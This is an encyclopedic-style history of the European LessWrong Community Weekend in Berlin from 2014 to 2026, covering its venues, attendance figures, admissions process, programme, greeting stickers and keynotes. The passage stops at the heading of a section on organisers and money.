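# The European LessWrong Community Weekend: its founding in Berlin and its growth

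## How Berlin meetup volunteers started the weekend in 2014

The LessWrong Community Weekend (LWCW) is a yearly gathering in Berlin for readers of LessWrong and people with similar interests. LessWrong is an online forum about clear reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Volunteers from its Berlin meetup held the first weekend in April 2014 as the European Community Weekend, and 47 people came. For 2026, the Berlin Rationalist Community advertised four days for more than 250 "aspiring rationalists", a term members of the LessWrong community use for themselves as people trying to reason and decide better. Attendees run most of the sessions, and the organisers are unpaid.

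Forty-seven is the number of people who came, while 250 is only the number planned. Nearly everything on record about the weekend comes from posts by organisers and attendees, who reported at various times how many places were planned, how many people had signed up and how many came. These figures can differ even for a single year.

### LessWrong's local groups and the one in Berlin

Eliezer Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Much of the discussion there drew on the Sequences, his long series of essays about evidence, probability and cognitive bias. By May 2012 readers were also meeting in person, or about to, in nearly thirty places around the world. That month's *Weekly LW Meetups* (2012) urged anyone without a meetup nearby to start one. It listed 19 places with regular meetups, of which only London, Oxford and Cambridge were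 in Europe. Elsewhere in Europe, it listed single meetups in Brussels, Moscow and Copenhagen, and a first meeting in Berlin on 5 June.

LessWrong had few readers in Europe at first. In one of the forum's reader surveys, 895 of about 1,640 respondents lived in the United States, compared with 144 in the United Kingdom, 68 in Germany and 35 in Finland. According to *First German Meeting*, six people, mostly from southern Germany, came to the country's first LessWrong meeting in Munich.

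The Berlin group began small. A mathematician and programmer who posts as blob had met one other local reader twice when two more Berliners, who had been reading the forum without posting, got in touch. They then set up a wiki entry and a mailing list. *Meetup : First Berlin meetup* was the group's first invitation to strangers, for a gathering in the courtyard of a trattoria on Friedrichstraße. In *Meetup : Berlin Meetup*, the host of a later evening expected at least eight people, probably the biggest gathering so far. The agenda included a calibration game, in which players find out how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and half an hour on the purpose of the meetup. In February 2013, blob (2013) announced an evening on rationality habits, personal commitments and perhaps mindfulness meditation. Habits and meditation were also on the programme of the first weekend.

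Six to ten people usually came to a Berlin meetup in early 2013. Other German groups were forming at the same time, and *Weekly LW Meetups* (2013) lists a meetup in Bielefeld and a first one in Frankfurt that February. So the first European weekend was hosted by a small group, which invited people from many other groups of about the same size and people who had no local group.

### The announcement of January 2014

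The invitation, *European Community Weekend in Berlin*, was posted in late January 2014 and signed by John, Tristan, Alexander, Matthias, Christian and "everyone else from the Berlin LessWrong meetup". John handled sign-ups, and Tristan handled offers of talks. The organizers described the weekend as a larger version of a local meetup, meant to bring the community closer together and give readers with no group nearby a way to get involved. They added "European" to the headline after a reader suggested it in the comments to make clear that the event was not just for Germans.

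The weekend ran from the evening of Friday 11 April to early afternoon on Sunday 13 April at the Odyssee Hostel. Each participant paid €70, which covered two nights in a shared room, two breakfasts and a share of the rent for a conference room with a projector and wifi. Other meals cost extra, and at least one attendee didn't realize this until he arrived.

The organisers called the event "participant driven" and asked readers to help with the content. For Saturday, they could already promise a workshop on building habits, an introduction to meditation with a practice session, and clicker training (a way of teaching by marking the right behaviour with a sound). Anyone could also give a five-minute lightning talk on a subject they cared about. Saturday night was open for conversation, nightlife or an exercise in stretching one's social comfort zone, and Sunday was open for any projects people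 brought.

Places filled quickly. When asked how many people could attend, an organiser replied that the conference room would fit 40, "maybe more", and that the group had booked 30 beds but could surely add more. By then 35 people had said they were definitely interested, and another four to ten were undecided. Only one had completed the sign-up, because that meant transferring money, often across a border, and the banks were slow. The list closed at 40 tentative sign-ups, according to a later comment, and an update to the post then gave the number of participants as "slightly over 40". John and Tristan asked latecomers to write anyway, in case somebody dropped out and to help the group judge how many people to plan for next time.

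One reader who could not come hoped for more notice in future. The request met with some surprise, since April was still two and a half months away. The reader answered that conventions usually set their dates much further ahead, so that people can keep the weekend free and find cheap flights, and that he had only one free weekend left before May. A commenter granted the point but replied that the event was not yet a big convention, and was meant to gather the people most eager to start a European community and begin something others could build on. The same commenter proposed that would-be organisers meet on the Sunday of the weekend to settle the next date and city, and aim for six months' notice. Going by the dates in *European Community Weekend 2015 - Followup* (2015), the second edition was announced about half a year before it took place.

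### What happened at the first edition

Gunnar Zarncke (2014), who attended but did not organise, opened the *European Community Weekend in Berlin Impressions Thread* on the evening the weekend ended. The organisers published their own account, the *European Community Weekend 2014 retrospective* (2014), on 29 April. Both are warm, as one would expect from hosts and happy guests, and people who had a dull time were less likely to post. The criticisms are more informative than the praise, and both accounts make the same main criticism, that there was too much lecturing and it ran late.

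The organisers had planned half-hour breaks between talks, but audiences joined in so eagerly that most speakers overran and used up a considerable part of the breaks. This left less time for European readers to build connections, which was the purpose of the weekend. Much of the connecting happened in the evenings instead, when people went to a park to play ultimate frisbee, climb trees and learn partner acrobatics. The organisers resolved to allow far more time for questions with a LessWrong crowd, and to moderate the discussion.

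Attendees disagreed about why talks overran. One blamed listeners who interrupted with questions that could have waited and then argued with the answer. He had cut off two such exchanges on the Sunday and wished he had done it sooner. Another attendee didn't think there had been too many questions and wanted more time for them. He or she argued that critical discussion is central to what aspiring rationalists do, and that speakers should be challenged when they make claims without sufficient reasons. The first replied that a talk is a poor setting for this because neither side can look up references on the spot, and that speakers could share a reading list separately. He suggested that listeners ask their questions but not follow up on the replies.

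There was more agreement that the programme should shrink. One participant was too tired to socialise after a day of workshops and a timed contest in Fermi estimation (rough calculation of unknown quantities). He suggested limiting any stretch of lecturing to 25 minutes. His favourite part was a Socratic dialogue, a moderated group discussion that was not on the official programme. He came across it on the Friday night because it was being held in his bedroom. The organisers also singled it out for its depth.

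Another attendee noticed that, because everything took place in one room, nearly everybody went to every workshop, and the few who skipped one had nobody to talk to. She wanted it to be clearer that sessions were voluntary, and she wanted more of the short talks, which she thought were the best part. The organisers had invited attendees to fill ten five-minute slots, but too few volunteered, so some talks stretched to ten minutes. She had not volunteered because she assumed there would be plenty of speakers. For 2015 the organisers took a venue with several seminar rooms and ran sessions in parallel.

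The organisers underestimated how many people would sign up. The number was above the top of their 90% confidence intervals, the ranges they thought had a nine-in-ten chance of containing it. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that should happen about one time in twenty. They expanded the event to 25% beyond the planned maximum and still rejected many applications. They did not say how many, so the real demand in 2014 remains unknown.

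The attendance figure of 47 comes from a comment under *European Community Weekend 2015*, the announcement post for the second edition. The commenter was correcting a reader's claim about which LessWrong meeting had been the largest on the European mainland. The figure doesn't quite match the 25% increase over the planned maximum, which would mean 50 people if that maximum was the conference room's capacity of 40. The organisers may have planned for about 38, a few places may have stayed empty, or the percentage may have been rounded. All of these explanations put attendance at about 50, in a room chosen for 40.

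It is harder to tell whether the weekend linked local groups, as the organisers hoped. One good example comes from *Meetup Notes*, where Zarncke wrote that he reported on Berlin at a Hamburg meetup soon afterwards, to a group that included two visitors from the Bielefeld and Paderborn meetup. The group tried a memory exercise from one of the Berlin workshops and planned a joint meetup over Skype. Some of the people in Berlin also already knew one another from the LessWrong Study Hall, an online chat room where readers work alongside each other, and the organisers credited them with much of the weekend's good cheer.

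### The greeting stickers

The most discussed feature of the weekend was a set of stickers for participants' extended name tags. One symbol meant "accepting hugs as a form of greeting" and another meant no touching. A further tag invoked Crocker's Rules, by which the wearer invites blunt feedback. An organiser explained in the comments that hugging and keeping one's distance are competing norms. Strangers normally keep their distance, so anyone who would like a hug has to break the norm and impose on the other person. In a crowd of huggers, the pressure falls on people who prefer distance. Stickers would let both groups show what they wanted without negotiating it each time.

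This worked very well for most people. One respondent to the organisers' survey reported getting "two orders of magnitude more hugs" than usual, and Zarncke was glad to avoid the awkwardness of not knowing whether to shake hands, hug or just talk.

The tags worked badly for the minority who did not want to be touched. One attendee, who believed they were the only person wearing the no-touching tag in earnest, had to break off several hugs, including one from someone wearing the same tag as a joke. Another became distressed, and everyone who came to help hugged and patted them regardless of the tag. An organiser who had helped choose the symbols admitted to overlooking one.

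Part of the trouble was that the two symbols looked alike. Both had a red and a blue circle, which overlapped in one and were apart in the other, and the difference was hard to spot for someone already leaning in for a hug. The organisers had considered printing the no-touching sticker in warning colours but decided against it because they did not want keeping one's distance to look dangerous or negative.

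The larger part was a wrong forecast. The organisers had expected about seven in ten people to welcome hugs, but about nine in ten did. If all 47 attendees had worn one of the two stickers, the forecast would have meant about 14 people who did not want to be touched, and the actual share about five. With 14, people would meet exceptions often enough to keep checking the stickers, but with five, they stop looking because the answer is nearly always yes. The attendee who had been in distress described doing this to others, several times looking at a tag and finding their body preparing for the hug before they had taken in what the symbol meant.

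There was also no sticker for people in between, who liked hugs from some people or wanted to be asked first. Some of them wore both symbols, and one commenter objected that this weakened the signal for those who meant "no touching" strictly. People disagreed about what wearing neither meant. One commenter had taken it as "please ask", while the attendee who had been in distress thought it implied that you were open to hugs, so the no-touching tag was the sensible choice for someone in the middle. Other complaints were that a hug sticker doesn't show how long or close a hug its wearer wants, and that reading stickers makes people worse at reading faces and posture.

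The person who had fended off the hugs offered to put up with them, since a hugging culture seemed good for the community and they did not want to burden everybody else with rules. Another commenter firmly disagreed, saying that respecting someone's physical boundaries is not a burden and that organisers should stress that the stickers must be respected. Suggestions for a better design included completely different colours and a picture of a hedgehog. The organisers agreed that the symbols had to be easier to tell apart and promised to improve them.

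### Plans for a second weekend

When the organisers published the *European Community Weekend 2014 retrospective*, they were already preparing a 2015 edition, which they wanted to be bigger and to leave more room for discussion and social activities. They hoped the weekend would become a regular event and thought it might alternate between cities, since other European groups had shown interest in hosting something similar.

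The alternation never happened. The second edition was held at another hostel in Berlin, and the Berlin Rationalist Community still describes the weekend as a yearly gathering that Berlin hosts. Before the first event had taken place, a commenter under the January announcement jokingly declared Berlin the official city of the European LessWrong community, citing its unbroken record of hosting the event.

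## How venue and capacity set the size of the event

After the first edition at the Odyssee Hostel, the organisers moved the weekend in June 2015 to a youth hostel by the Wannsee, a lake in south-west Berlin, and every in-person edition since has taken place there. The event's maximum size has depended mostly on how much of the hostel the organisers booked.

### The hostel at Wannsee

The Jugendherberge Berlin-Am Wannsee, a youth hostel, stands between forest and water, halfway from central Berlin to Potsdam and half a kilometre from a suburban railway station. It has six meeting rooms, according to Jugendherberge's *Youth Hostel Berlin-Am Wannsee*. The largest seats 110 people in rows, the smallest 15, and the other four between 34 and 48 each.

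Sessions ran in parallel, and anyone who skipped them all now had somewhere to go. In 2015 people swam in the lake, looked at the stars through a telescope and built a large blanket fort. The organisers wrote in *European Community Weekend 2015* that participants liked this freedom and that they would plan the next edition the same way. A minor drawback was that people spread over a whole site are harder to keep informed, and some participants told the organisers that they had trouble finding out what was happening where.

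Most participants sleep in shared four-bed rooms. Some rooms have their own bathroom, while others share a shower with one other room, according to *Jugendherberge Berlin Am Wannsee* on the booking site Turismocity. The hostel's policies prevent the organisers from selling a place without a bed, as they told a Berliner in the comments under *Less Wrong Community Weekend 2022* (2022). Locals may go home at night, but their ticket still includes a bed. The number of beds the organisers book therefore limits how many people can attend.

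### The editions from 2014 to 2026

The table lists the number of places organisers planned separately from the attendance that they or others reported afterwards. A question mark means that no published figure is known. The last column gives the edition number that organisers used when they announced the event.

| Edition | Dates | Venue | Nights | Places planned | People reported | Announced as |
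|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11–13 April | Odyssee Hostel | 2 | about 40 | 47 came | – |
| 2015 | 12–14 June | Wannsee | 2 | 80 | 80 signed up, 74 came | second |
| 2016 | 2–4 September | Wannsee | 2 | 100 | ? | – |
| 2017 | 1–3 September | Wannsee | 2 | ? | ? | fourth |
| 2018 | 7–9 September | Wannsee | 2 | ? | ? | fifth |
| 2019 | 30 August–2 September | Wannsee | 3 | ? ("biggest one yet") | ? | 6th |
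| 2020 | ? | online | – | – | ? | ? |
| 2021 | ? | online | – | – | ? | 8th |
| 2022 | 26–29 August | Wannsee | 3 | ? | ? | 7th |
| 2023 | 22–25 September | Wannsee | 3 | 150 | ? | 10th |
| 2024 | 13–16 September | Wannsee | 3 | 250 or more | ? (fully booked) | 11th |
| 2025 | 29 August–1 September | Wannsee | 3 | 250 or more | ? | 12th |
| 2026 | 11–14 September | Wannsee | 3 | 250 or more | ? | 13th |

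According to a comment under LessWrong Deutschland's *European Community Weekend 2016* (2015), the 2016 event would have 100 places instead of 80, with some held back until a month before the event. LessWrong Deutschland e.V. is the registered German association that signs many of the announcements. According to a later comment, about 20 places were still free and 5 to 15 people were signing up each month. If the planned total was still 100, about 80 people had signed up by then, as many as in the whole of 2015. At that pace, the remaining places would have filled within four months.

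LessWrong Deutschland's *European Community Weekend 2017* (2017) and *European Community Weekend 2018 Announcement* (2018) do not give a total number of participants. A commenter on the 2017 post recalled that earlier editions had no registration deadline and "a capped number of participants".

LessWrong Deutschland (2019) called the 2019 edition "the biggest one yet" in the first announcement, before the organisers had accepted anybody, so the phrase could only have described a plan. The plan seems to have worked, because LessWrong Deutschland offered the last ten places in a reminder less than four weeks before the start. If the 2016 edition really had its 100 places, the 2019 edition must have had more, but how many more is unknown.

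The organisers also added a third night in 2019. People had previously left on Sunday afternoon, but they could now stay through Sunday evening, check out on Monday morning and use some of the conference rooms until 3 p.m. Every in-person edition since has kept the extra night.

In their announcement for 2022, the organisers said that about 20% more people usually wanted to come than there were places. They gave no totals, so this could mean 120 applicants for 100 places or 180 for 150.

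### Taking over the whole building

The largest known expansion came in 2024. Early that year, the organisers announced in *LWCW 2024 Save The Date* (2024) that they were "expanding to 250 attendees", 100 more than they had planned for in 2023. They did this by booking the entire hostel, so there would be no other guests. Besides the extra beds, they expected this to give participants more kinds of space and "a higher sense of security and freedom".

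Sources disagree on how many beds the hostel has. A brochure from Jugendherberge (2023) gives a total of 149 beds in 21 rooms, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The same brochure lists 3 single rooms, 9 doubles, 73 four-bed rooms and 2 six-person apartments, which add up to 87 rooms and 325 beds. Turismocity gives 285 beds, which is much closer to 325 than to 149, and 250 people could not sleep in 149 beds.

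The hostel has 285 to 325 beds, so an event with 250 attendees fills 77% to 88% of them. Not all of the remaining beds are usable, since a family may not fill its room and the organisers match roommates by sleeping habits and preferred gender. For 2026 they also promised separate accommodation for anyone who caught Covid. The hostel may have space for a few dozen more people, but not for another increase like the one from 150 to 250.

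The meeting rooms limit the size of the event more than the beds do. When somebody asked in 2024 whether participants had to sleep at the hostel, a Berliner outside the organising team replied that a discount for sleeping elsewhere was unlikely, because the limit was space in the workshop rooms, not the number of beds. The hostel's figures support this. The six rooms seat 275 people in total with chairs in rows, but only 120 with chairs in circles, which suit discussions and group exercises better. The largest room can't hold 250 people in any arrangement. At an edition of that size, if every room is set up in circles, more than half the participants have to be elsewhere. They can use the lawn, the beach volleyball court and the lake next to the building, which is easier when there are no other guests, but space would be tight in rain.

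Since 2024 the organisers have announced "250+" attendees every year. A full building explains this well, and further growth would probably require a different venue or letting some attendees sleep elsewhere.

The dates also depend on when venues are available. In 2024 the weekend clashed with EAGx Berlin, a regional conference for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Many people belong to both communities, and one commenter who had been to both events thought attempting them at once would be a really bad idea. The organisers blamed the clash on the limited availability of conference centres. As a compromise, they offered a cheaper ticket to people who wanted to spend the days at EAGx and the nights at Wannsee.

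The hostel filled up despite the clash. In *Fully booked—LessWrong Community weekend* (2024), the organisers expected to close applications at the end of July, once the last 50 places had gone. They later put further applicants on a waiting list and closed the form on 19 August. The bookings don't show how many people took part, because guests with the cheaper ticket took up beds but spent most of the weekend across town, and the organisers did not publish how many such guests there were.

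### Why the figures do not make one growth curve

Attendance rose from 47 in 2014 to 74 in 2015, an increase of 57%. Planned places rose from 150 in 2023 to 250 in 2024, an increase of 67%. Because the later figures count places on offer rather than people who came, the more than fivefold difference between 47 and 250 doesn't measure growth in attendance.

Figures for both planned places and attendance exist for the first two editions, and they give different growth rates. Planned places doubled, from about 40 to 80, while attendance rose by only 57%. Attendance grew less because the organisers had overfilled the first edition, and because six of the 80 people who signed up for the second stayed away without telling anyone, so nobody else could use their places.

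Six out of 80 is 7.5%. If the same share had stayed away in 2024, about 19 of 250 people would have been absent, leaving about 231. Actual attendance could have been higher, since the organisers had a waiting list and wrote "250+" rather than 250, or lower because of EAGx. This is only a guess at the size of the error.

The numbers of planned places form a consistent series: about 40, then 80, 100, 150 and 250, with gaps between 2016 and 2023. They reflect the organisers' decisions, rising when the organisers book more of a building and staying flat when they don't. They don't show how many people wanted to come, because the places ran out in 2014, 2015 and 2024. Demand could have grown steadily or been well above capacity from the start.

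The event also grew longer, so the number of places alone understates its growth. The organisers planned for 80 people to stay two nights in 2015, or 160 nights of accommodation, and for 250 people to stay three nights in 2024, or 750. Planned nights of accommodation therefore grew nearly fivefold, while the number of places grew about threefold.

### How far the posts can be trusted

Organisers have a strong reason to write a post before each edition, because they need people to apply, but much less reason to write one afterwards, when they are tired. They published retrospectives with figures and criticism for 2014 and 2015. There is no known later retrospective by the organisers, and no known published head count for 2024, 2025 or September 2026.

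Attendees' accounts fill some of the gap, but they don't give numbers. A participant who had no part in organising the second edition opened the *European Community Weekend 2015 Impressions Thread* (2015) to collect comments and photos, and called the weekend "plain awesome". Readers in Karlsruhe held a meetup to reflect on the 2022 edition. Posts like these are good evidence that people enjoyed themselves, but they don't reliably show how many attended.

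Even the retrospectives contain small errors. The organisers counted participants from 16 countries in 2015 but listed 15. Their percentages for men, women and others fit a group of 73 (53, 18 and 2 people) but not 74, perhaps because one person left the question blank. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the attendance figure of 74, which matches the 80 sign-ups and six absences that an organiser gave separately in the same post.

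The announcements have a different weakness, which is that organisers reuse old text. In both 2019 and 2022 they wrote, in nearly the same words, that they would put up four wall-sized planners and that attendees would fill them with more than 50 sessions. It's as likely that somebody copied the paragraph as that the two editions were about equally large. In 2024 "250+" described a new plan, and there is a later notice that the places had gone. In 2025 and 2026 the phrase may just have been copied from the previous year's announcement.

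Copying may also explain the odd numbering. The organisers called 2021 the 8th year, 2022 the 7th and 2023 the 10th. The numbers for 2021 and 2023 are right if every year since 2014 counts, online or not, but that would make 2022 the 9th. It is the 7th only if the online editions are left out, and 2023 would then be the 8th. Perhaps the organisers decided in 2022 to leave out the online years and changed their minds a year later. However, they had used the same sentence in 2019 with "6th year" instead of "7th year", and 2020 was the 7th year if its online edition counts. Somebody could have copied the text from 2020 and overlooked the number. Both explanations fit, and the organisers don't seem to have commented on the numbering.

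They have counted every year since 2023, so the "13th" weekend of 2026 was the eleventh in person.

### Is it the largest?

In 2023, with 150 places, the organisers called the weekend "Europe's largest rationalist social gathering". The next year they planned 250 places and called it the world's largest before they had accepted anyone. By the summer they were less sure, and advertised "The biggest one the World Europe has seen". The word "World" was probably crossed out in the original, as a joke at their own expense.

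The main event page for 2025 still called the weekend the world's largest, while *LessWrong Community Weekend 2025 applications are open* (2025) called it "among the largest". For 2026 the organizers described it as "one of the world's largest", and another notice called it "one large rationalist social gathering".

The weekend's obvious rival is LessOnline, a yearly festival of blogging and "truthseeking" in Berkeley, California. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, hosts it at Lighthaven, its conference venue. LessOnline first took place in 2024, a few months before that year's weekend in Berlin. The hosts reported in *LessOnline 2025* (2025) that they had invited more than 100 writers to the first festival free of charge, that most came, and that they had sold over 300 tickets.

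Ticket numbers can also overstate attendance. But even if only 50 of the writers came and 7.5% of ticket holders stayed at home, as in Berlin in 2015, LessOnline would still have had nearly 330 people, well above 250. The Berlin weekend was therefore very unlikely to have been the world's largest in 2024. Its organisers first made that claim before LessOnline had happened, but they repeated it for 2025, after LessOnline had taken place.

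The gap may have widened since, but there are only forecasts for later years. In early 2025, people betting on a prediction market expected 577 people at that year's LessOnline. On an undated version of the festival's website, Ben Pace and the Lightcone team expected about 700 over the course of the weekend. That figure is even harder to compare with Berlin's because LessOnline also sells day passes, so the total includes people who come on different days and are not there at the same time.

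LessOnline is fairly similar to the Berlin event, although one could defend the Berlin claim by stressing the word "social" and arguing that LessOnline is a festival for writers and their readers. LessOnline's guests also run their own sessions and talk late into the night around fires, and they named a dance party most often as their favourite activity in their feedback. One guest found it less touchy-feely than expected for "a rat event in the bay" ("rat" is short for rationalist).

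"Europe's largest" is a safer claim. No rationalist gathering in Europe is known to have more places, and the closest comparison, an effective altruism summer camp near Berlin a few days after the 2024 weekend, was planned for 150 people.

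## How participants are chosen and the programme is filled

Places ran out at both of the first two editions. In 2014 they went to the people who signed up first. John and Tristan told readers to sign up early, preferably before 1 February, because space was limited, and did not ask anyone why they wanted to come.

### From first come, first served to applications

The sign-up form for 2015 asked people which skills they could share or which activities they could offer. In *European Community Weekend 2015*, the organisers encouraged readers to list a topic even if they doubted its value. Their only reason was that more offers would make the programme easier to balance. Anyone who signed up before the 80 places were filled was accepted.

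Offering to contribute content began to affect admission in 2016. LessWrong Deutschland opened sign-ups early, and one reader who could not commit ten months ahead asked how long it was safe to wait. An organiser replied that late applicants had a good chance of getting in, and a better one if they offered content such as a lightning talk.

By 2018 there were two forms, one for the application and one for a contribution "to support your application". That April, in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2018 Keynote by Katja Grace on AI alignment*, Ackermann (2018) asked people still waiting for an acceptance to describe their "interests and super powers". He wrote that many others had already got in with a wide variety of workshops and talks. LessWrong Deutschland (2019) kept both forms the next year and promised a first round of selection in early May.

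*LessWrong Community Weekend 2020 Announcement* set aside 50 early-bird tickets with a simple application and "lenient selection". From 1 May, everyone else had to apply with ideas for a contribution, and the difficulty of getting in would depend on demand. Both kinds of ticket cost €175, so early birds got easier selection but no discount. The organisers wanted to bring together like-minded people, and their criteria were shared interests (such as rationality, EA and transhumanism), attitudes and ideas for contributions. The event later moved online because of the pandemic.

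In *Less Wrong Community Weekend 2022*, the organisers gave priority to applicants who seemed particularly interested or planned to run a session. They also asked anyone who could come for only one day to say so, since this might affect the decision.

Applicants had to wait for a decision, which was awkward for those who needed to book flights, so in 2023 the organisers split selection into three rounds. People who applied by 15 May would hear by the end of May, and those who applied by 12 June would hear on 21 June. The remaining tickets would be allocated over the following months. After the second deadline, Prowbell (2023) invited further applications in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2023 Updates* for a small number of tickets, including any freed by last-minute cancellations.

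The organisers used rounds for only one year. In *LessWrong Community Weekend 2024 [applications closed]* (2024), they went back to deciding on applications as they arrived and promised an answer within two weeks. They made the same promise for 2025. For 2026 they opened applications on 4 April but sent no acceptances before 1 May, so the earliest applicants waited almost four weeks.

### How hard it is to get in

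The organisers have never published a count of applications, but they have given three rough ratios. In 2022 they wrote that 20% more people want to come than there are places, which means about 83% can get in. In 2023 they reported that they had accepted more than 75% of applicants for 2022, which is consistent with that estimate. For 2025 they expected about 1.5 applications per place, which means they could accept about 67% of applicants.

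An applicant's chances are probably a little better than these ratios imply, because some accepted people cancel and the organisers can give their places to others. If one in ten accepted applicants had cancelled in 2025, the organisers would have had to accept about 278 of 375 applicants, or 74%, to fill 250 places.

Demand for places seems to have grown faster than the event itself. The number of places in 2022 is unknown, but if there were 150, as in 2023, the two ratios for 2022 suggest about 180 to 200 applicants, roughly half the 375 expected for 2025. The 375 is a forecast, which the organisers repeated in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026*, where it may be another sentence copied from the year before.

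Demand appeared weaker in the summer of 2024. Applications opened on 1 May, and 50 of the 250 places were still free on 16 July, when the organisers posted *Fully booked—LessWrong Community weekend*. They added the "Fully booked" notice later. The clash with EAGx Berlin probably kept some people away, so 2024 may understate the usual demand.

Application numbers also leave out people who never apply because the form puts them off. The organisers evidently worry about this. Since 2023, their advice to applicants has opened with the question of whether saying the wrong thing leads to rejection. They ask for honesty rather than polish, and more recently added that 100 to 300 words are enough.

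The organisers also now stress that nobody has to run a session. They still look for people who are excited to contribute, but they say that refilling the snack table, joining the emotional support team or being friendly company counts too. It is unclear how much a good workshop proposal helps an applicant today.

### The 2015 programme and the survey

Choosing people who bring sessions suits an unconference, where participants propose and run most of the sessions. The first edition was already participant-driven, but everyone sat in one room and talks overran. For 2015, the organisers ran sessions in parallel, promised shorter talks and reserved five hours for lightning talks. Speakers could sign up for some of the lightning-talk slots in advance and take others on the spot. If each talk took five minutes, as in 2014, there was time for up to 60, compared with ten slots the year before.

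The programme still included longer sessions. Kaj Sotala, who had asked after the first edition for less lecturing, ran a four-hour workshop on "debugging", in which people work through problems in their own lives. He based it on the methods of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. A professional facilitator led "relating games", exercises meant to help strangers trust each other. Daniel Böttger performed the second of his Seven Secular Sermons for the first time.

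The organisers then surveyed the participants and published the results in their follow-up to *European Community Weekend 2015*. Of 74 participants, 40 answered. Twenty-six of them (65%) found the amount of content just right, ten wanted more and four wanted slightly less. Thirty (75%) felt integrated or completely integrated in the community, nine felt "ok" and one felt slightly excluded.

The survey also asked what people liked and what would have made the event better. People most often said they liked the lightning talks and "the other participants", with 13 mentions each. The most common complaints, with seven mentions each, were that it was hard to tell which session was happening when and where, and that name tags fell apart or were not worn consistently. Six people wanted better food, although four had praised it. Four wanted a map, and four wanted a longer event.

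A response rate of 54% leaves a lot of room for error. If none of the 34 people who did not answer had felt integrated, the true share would be 41%, and if all of them had, it would be 86%. For the content question the range is 35% to 81%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who felt left out may well have been less inclined to respond, so 75% is probably too high.

The respondents were also well connected. Twenty-three of the 40 had known at least six other participants beforehand, and only six had known one or nobody. Even if the answers represent everyone who came, they mostly describe how included people felt among friends and acquaintances, so they are poor evidence of how newcomers felt.

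The age and gender figures appear to cover nearly all participants, not just the 40 respondents. The average age was 28.5, with a standard deviation of 6.3 years, so most participants were in their twenties or early thirties. Men made up 72.6%, women 24.7% and others 2.7%.

### From wall planners to a digital schedule

By 2019 the organisers routinely put up four wall-sized daily planners on Friday afternoon, and participants filled them with more than 50 talks, workshops and activities by Saturday morning. To run a session, a participant needed only a free slot and a room, and the announcements don't mention anyone approving sessions. Some people prepared their sessions weeks ahead, while others made them up on the spot.

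The organisers gave the same figures and wrote "our 7th year" for both 2020 and 2022, so they very likely copied the strange 2022 number from the 2020 text.

The organisers announced six planners and more than 100 sessions for 2023. The number of planners stayed at six in 2024 and rose to twelve in 2025, but the announced number of sessions is still "100+". Taken literally, that is one session for every 1.5 participants in 2023 and one for every 2.5 since the event expanded to 250 places. The session numbers are promises made months in advance, though, and nobody seems to have published a count of the sessions that took place.

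A hundred sessions over Saturday and Sunday would mean about eight a day in each of the hostel's six meeting rooms, which is possible only with sessions from early morning to late at night. But runs, swimming and many games take place elsewhere.

For 2026 the organisers replaced the planners with a digital schedule that participants could fill shortly before the weekend and at any time during it. The 2021 online edition was a precedent. According to *Online LessWrong Community Weekend* (2021), participants would get access to a shared schedule on the Monday before the event and fill it over the week. People can read a digital schedule on their phones, which should also help with the old complaint about finding sessions, a problem that matters more with 250 people than it did with 74.

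### What the sessions are about

For 2025, the organisers listed 35 examples of past sessions. These included double crux, in which two people who disagree look for the underlying question that would change both their minds, and a giant outdoor game of Penultima, a chess variant with secret rules. The list also included kung fu, stand-up comedy, meditation in the winter garden, workshops on polyamory and relationships, a talk on the neurobiology of psychedelics, and bedtime stories.

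Two of the 35 were about artificial intelligence: a question-and-answer session on AI safety and a session on handling the fear of AI doom. The 18 examples for 2026 included nuclear fusion, the future of education and whether objective moral truth exists, but none was plainly about AI. Organisers choose such examples to attract applicants, so the real share of AI sessions could be higher.

Most in-person editions have also had a keynote by an invited speaker. The table lists the ones whose speakers are known.

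| Edition | Speaker | Subject or field |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Michael Valentine Smith | ? |
| 2018 | Katja Grace | past, present and future of AI alignment |
| 2019 | Wanja Wiese | predictive processing, conscious machines and mind uploading |
| 2022 | Duncan Sabien | "The moments that matter" |
| 2023 | Malcolm Ocean | essayist and maker of a productivity app |
| 2024 | Anna Riedl | cognitive science of rationality |
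| 2025 | Michael Levin (online) | biology of cells and bioelectricity |
| 2025 | Kaj Sotala | writer on AI safety, emotions and the mind |

Only Grace's talk was directly about AI safety. She worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, and Ackermann promised her personal and professional view of efforts to prevent such risks. Wiese's talk was closer to philosophy. In the abstract that LessWrong Deutschland published, he started from the theory that the brain perceives and acts by predicting its sensory signals. He asked whether a machine that worked the same way would be conscious, and whether an uploaded copy of him would really be him.

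For 2026 the organisers named no keynote speaker and said that "the whole event" would be participant-driven. In earlier years they had said that most of the content would be participant-driven.

### Efforts to widen attendance

In 2020 the organisers said they wanted like-minded people. By 2023 they were trying to diversify the attendees, and especially encouraged people who felt closer to a neighbouring community, such as effective altruism or the readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. They also encouraged anyone who felt atypical in age, gender, sexuality, race, income or education. For 2025 they were looking for people "outside the stereotypical schema".

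The organisers tell newcomers that others will be new too, and one organiser wrote that he made his first real-life friends in effective altruism at the 2018 edition. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2024 [applications closed]* includes a note for people who might find the programme too intense. In it, Henry, an organiser, says that much of the programme terrifies him too and stresses that everything is optional.

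Parents have attended from the start. At the first edition, Zarncke was surprised to meet at least seven people with children and to find so much interest in his talk on parenting. Children under about two now come free, and the organisers arrange childcare if enough parents want it. For 2026, the organisers raised the age limit for half-price tickets from six to twelve. They said only "a couple of" older children usually attend.

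It is unknown whether any of this has changed who comes, because the organisers don't seem to have published age or gender figures since 2015. In a comment that year, a participant well over twice the median age said he had skipped the relating games, mainly because he feared the others would think he was out of place. He said he didn't mean this as a criticism, and that he would be inclined to join in with a group of more mixed ages.

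Other attendees found the amount of company tiring. One participant in the 2014 thread *European Community Weekend in Berlin Impressions* ran out of energy for other people about three hours into what he called a 40-hour meetup. Another was happier in 2015 because there were now "places to hide from people" as well as places to meet them. She also thought the crowd was large enough that hugging everyone was no longer the default.

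Attendees published little criticism after 2015. Most later comments are recommendations under announcement posts, often from people who plan to return. One man who had attended in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2023 called the event the "best weekend of the year".

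## How volunteers kept it going: organisers, money and the online years

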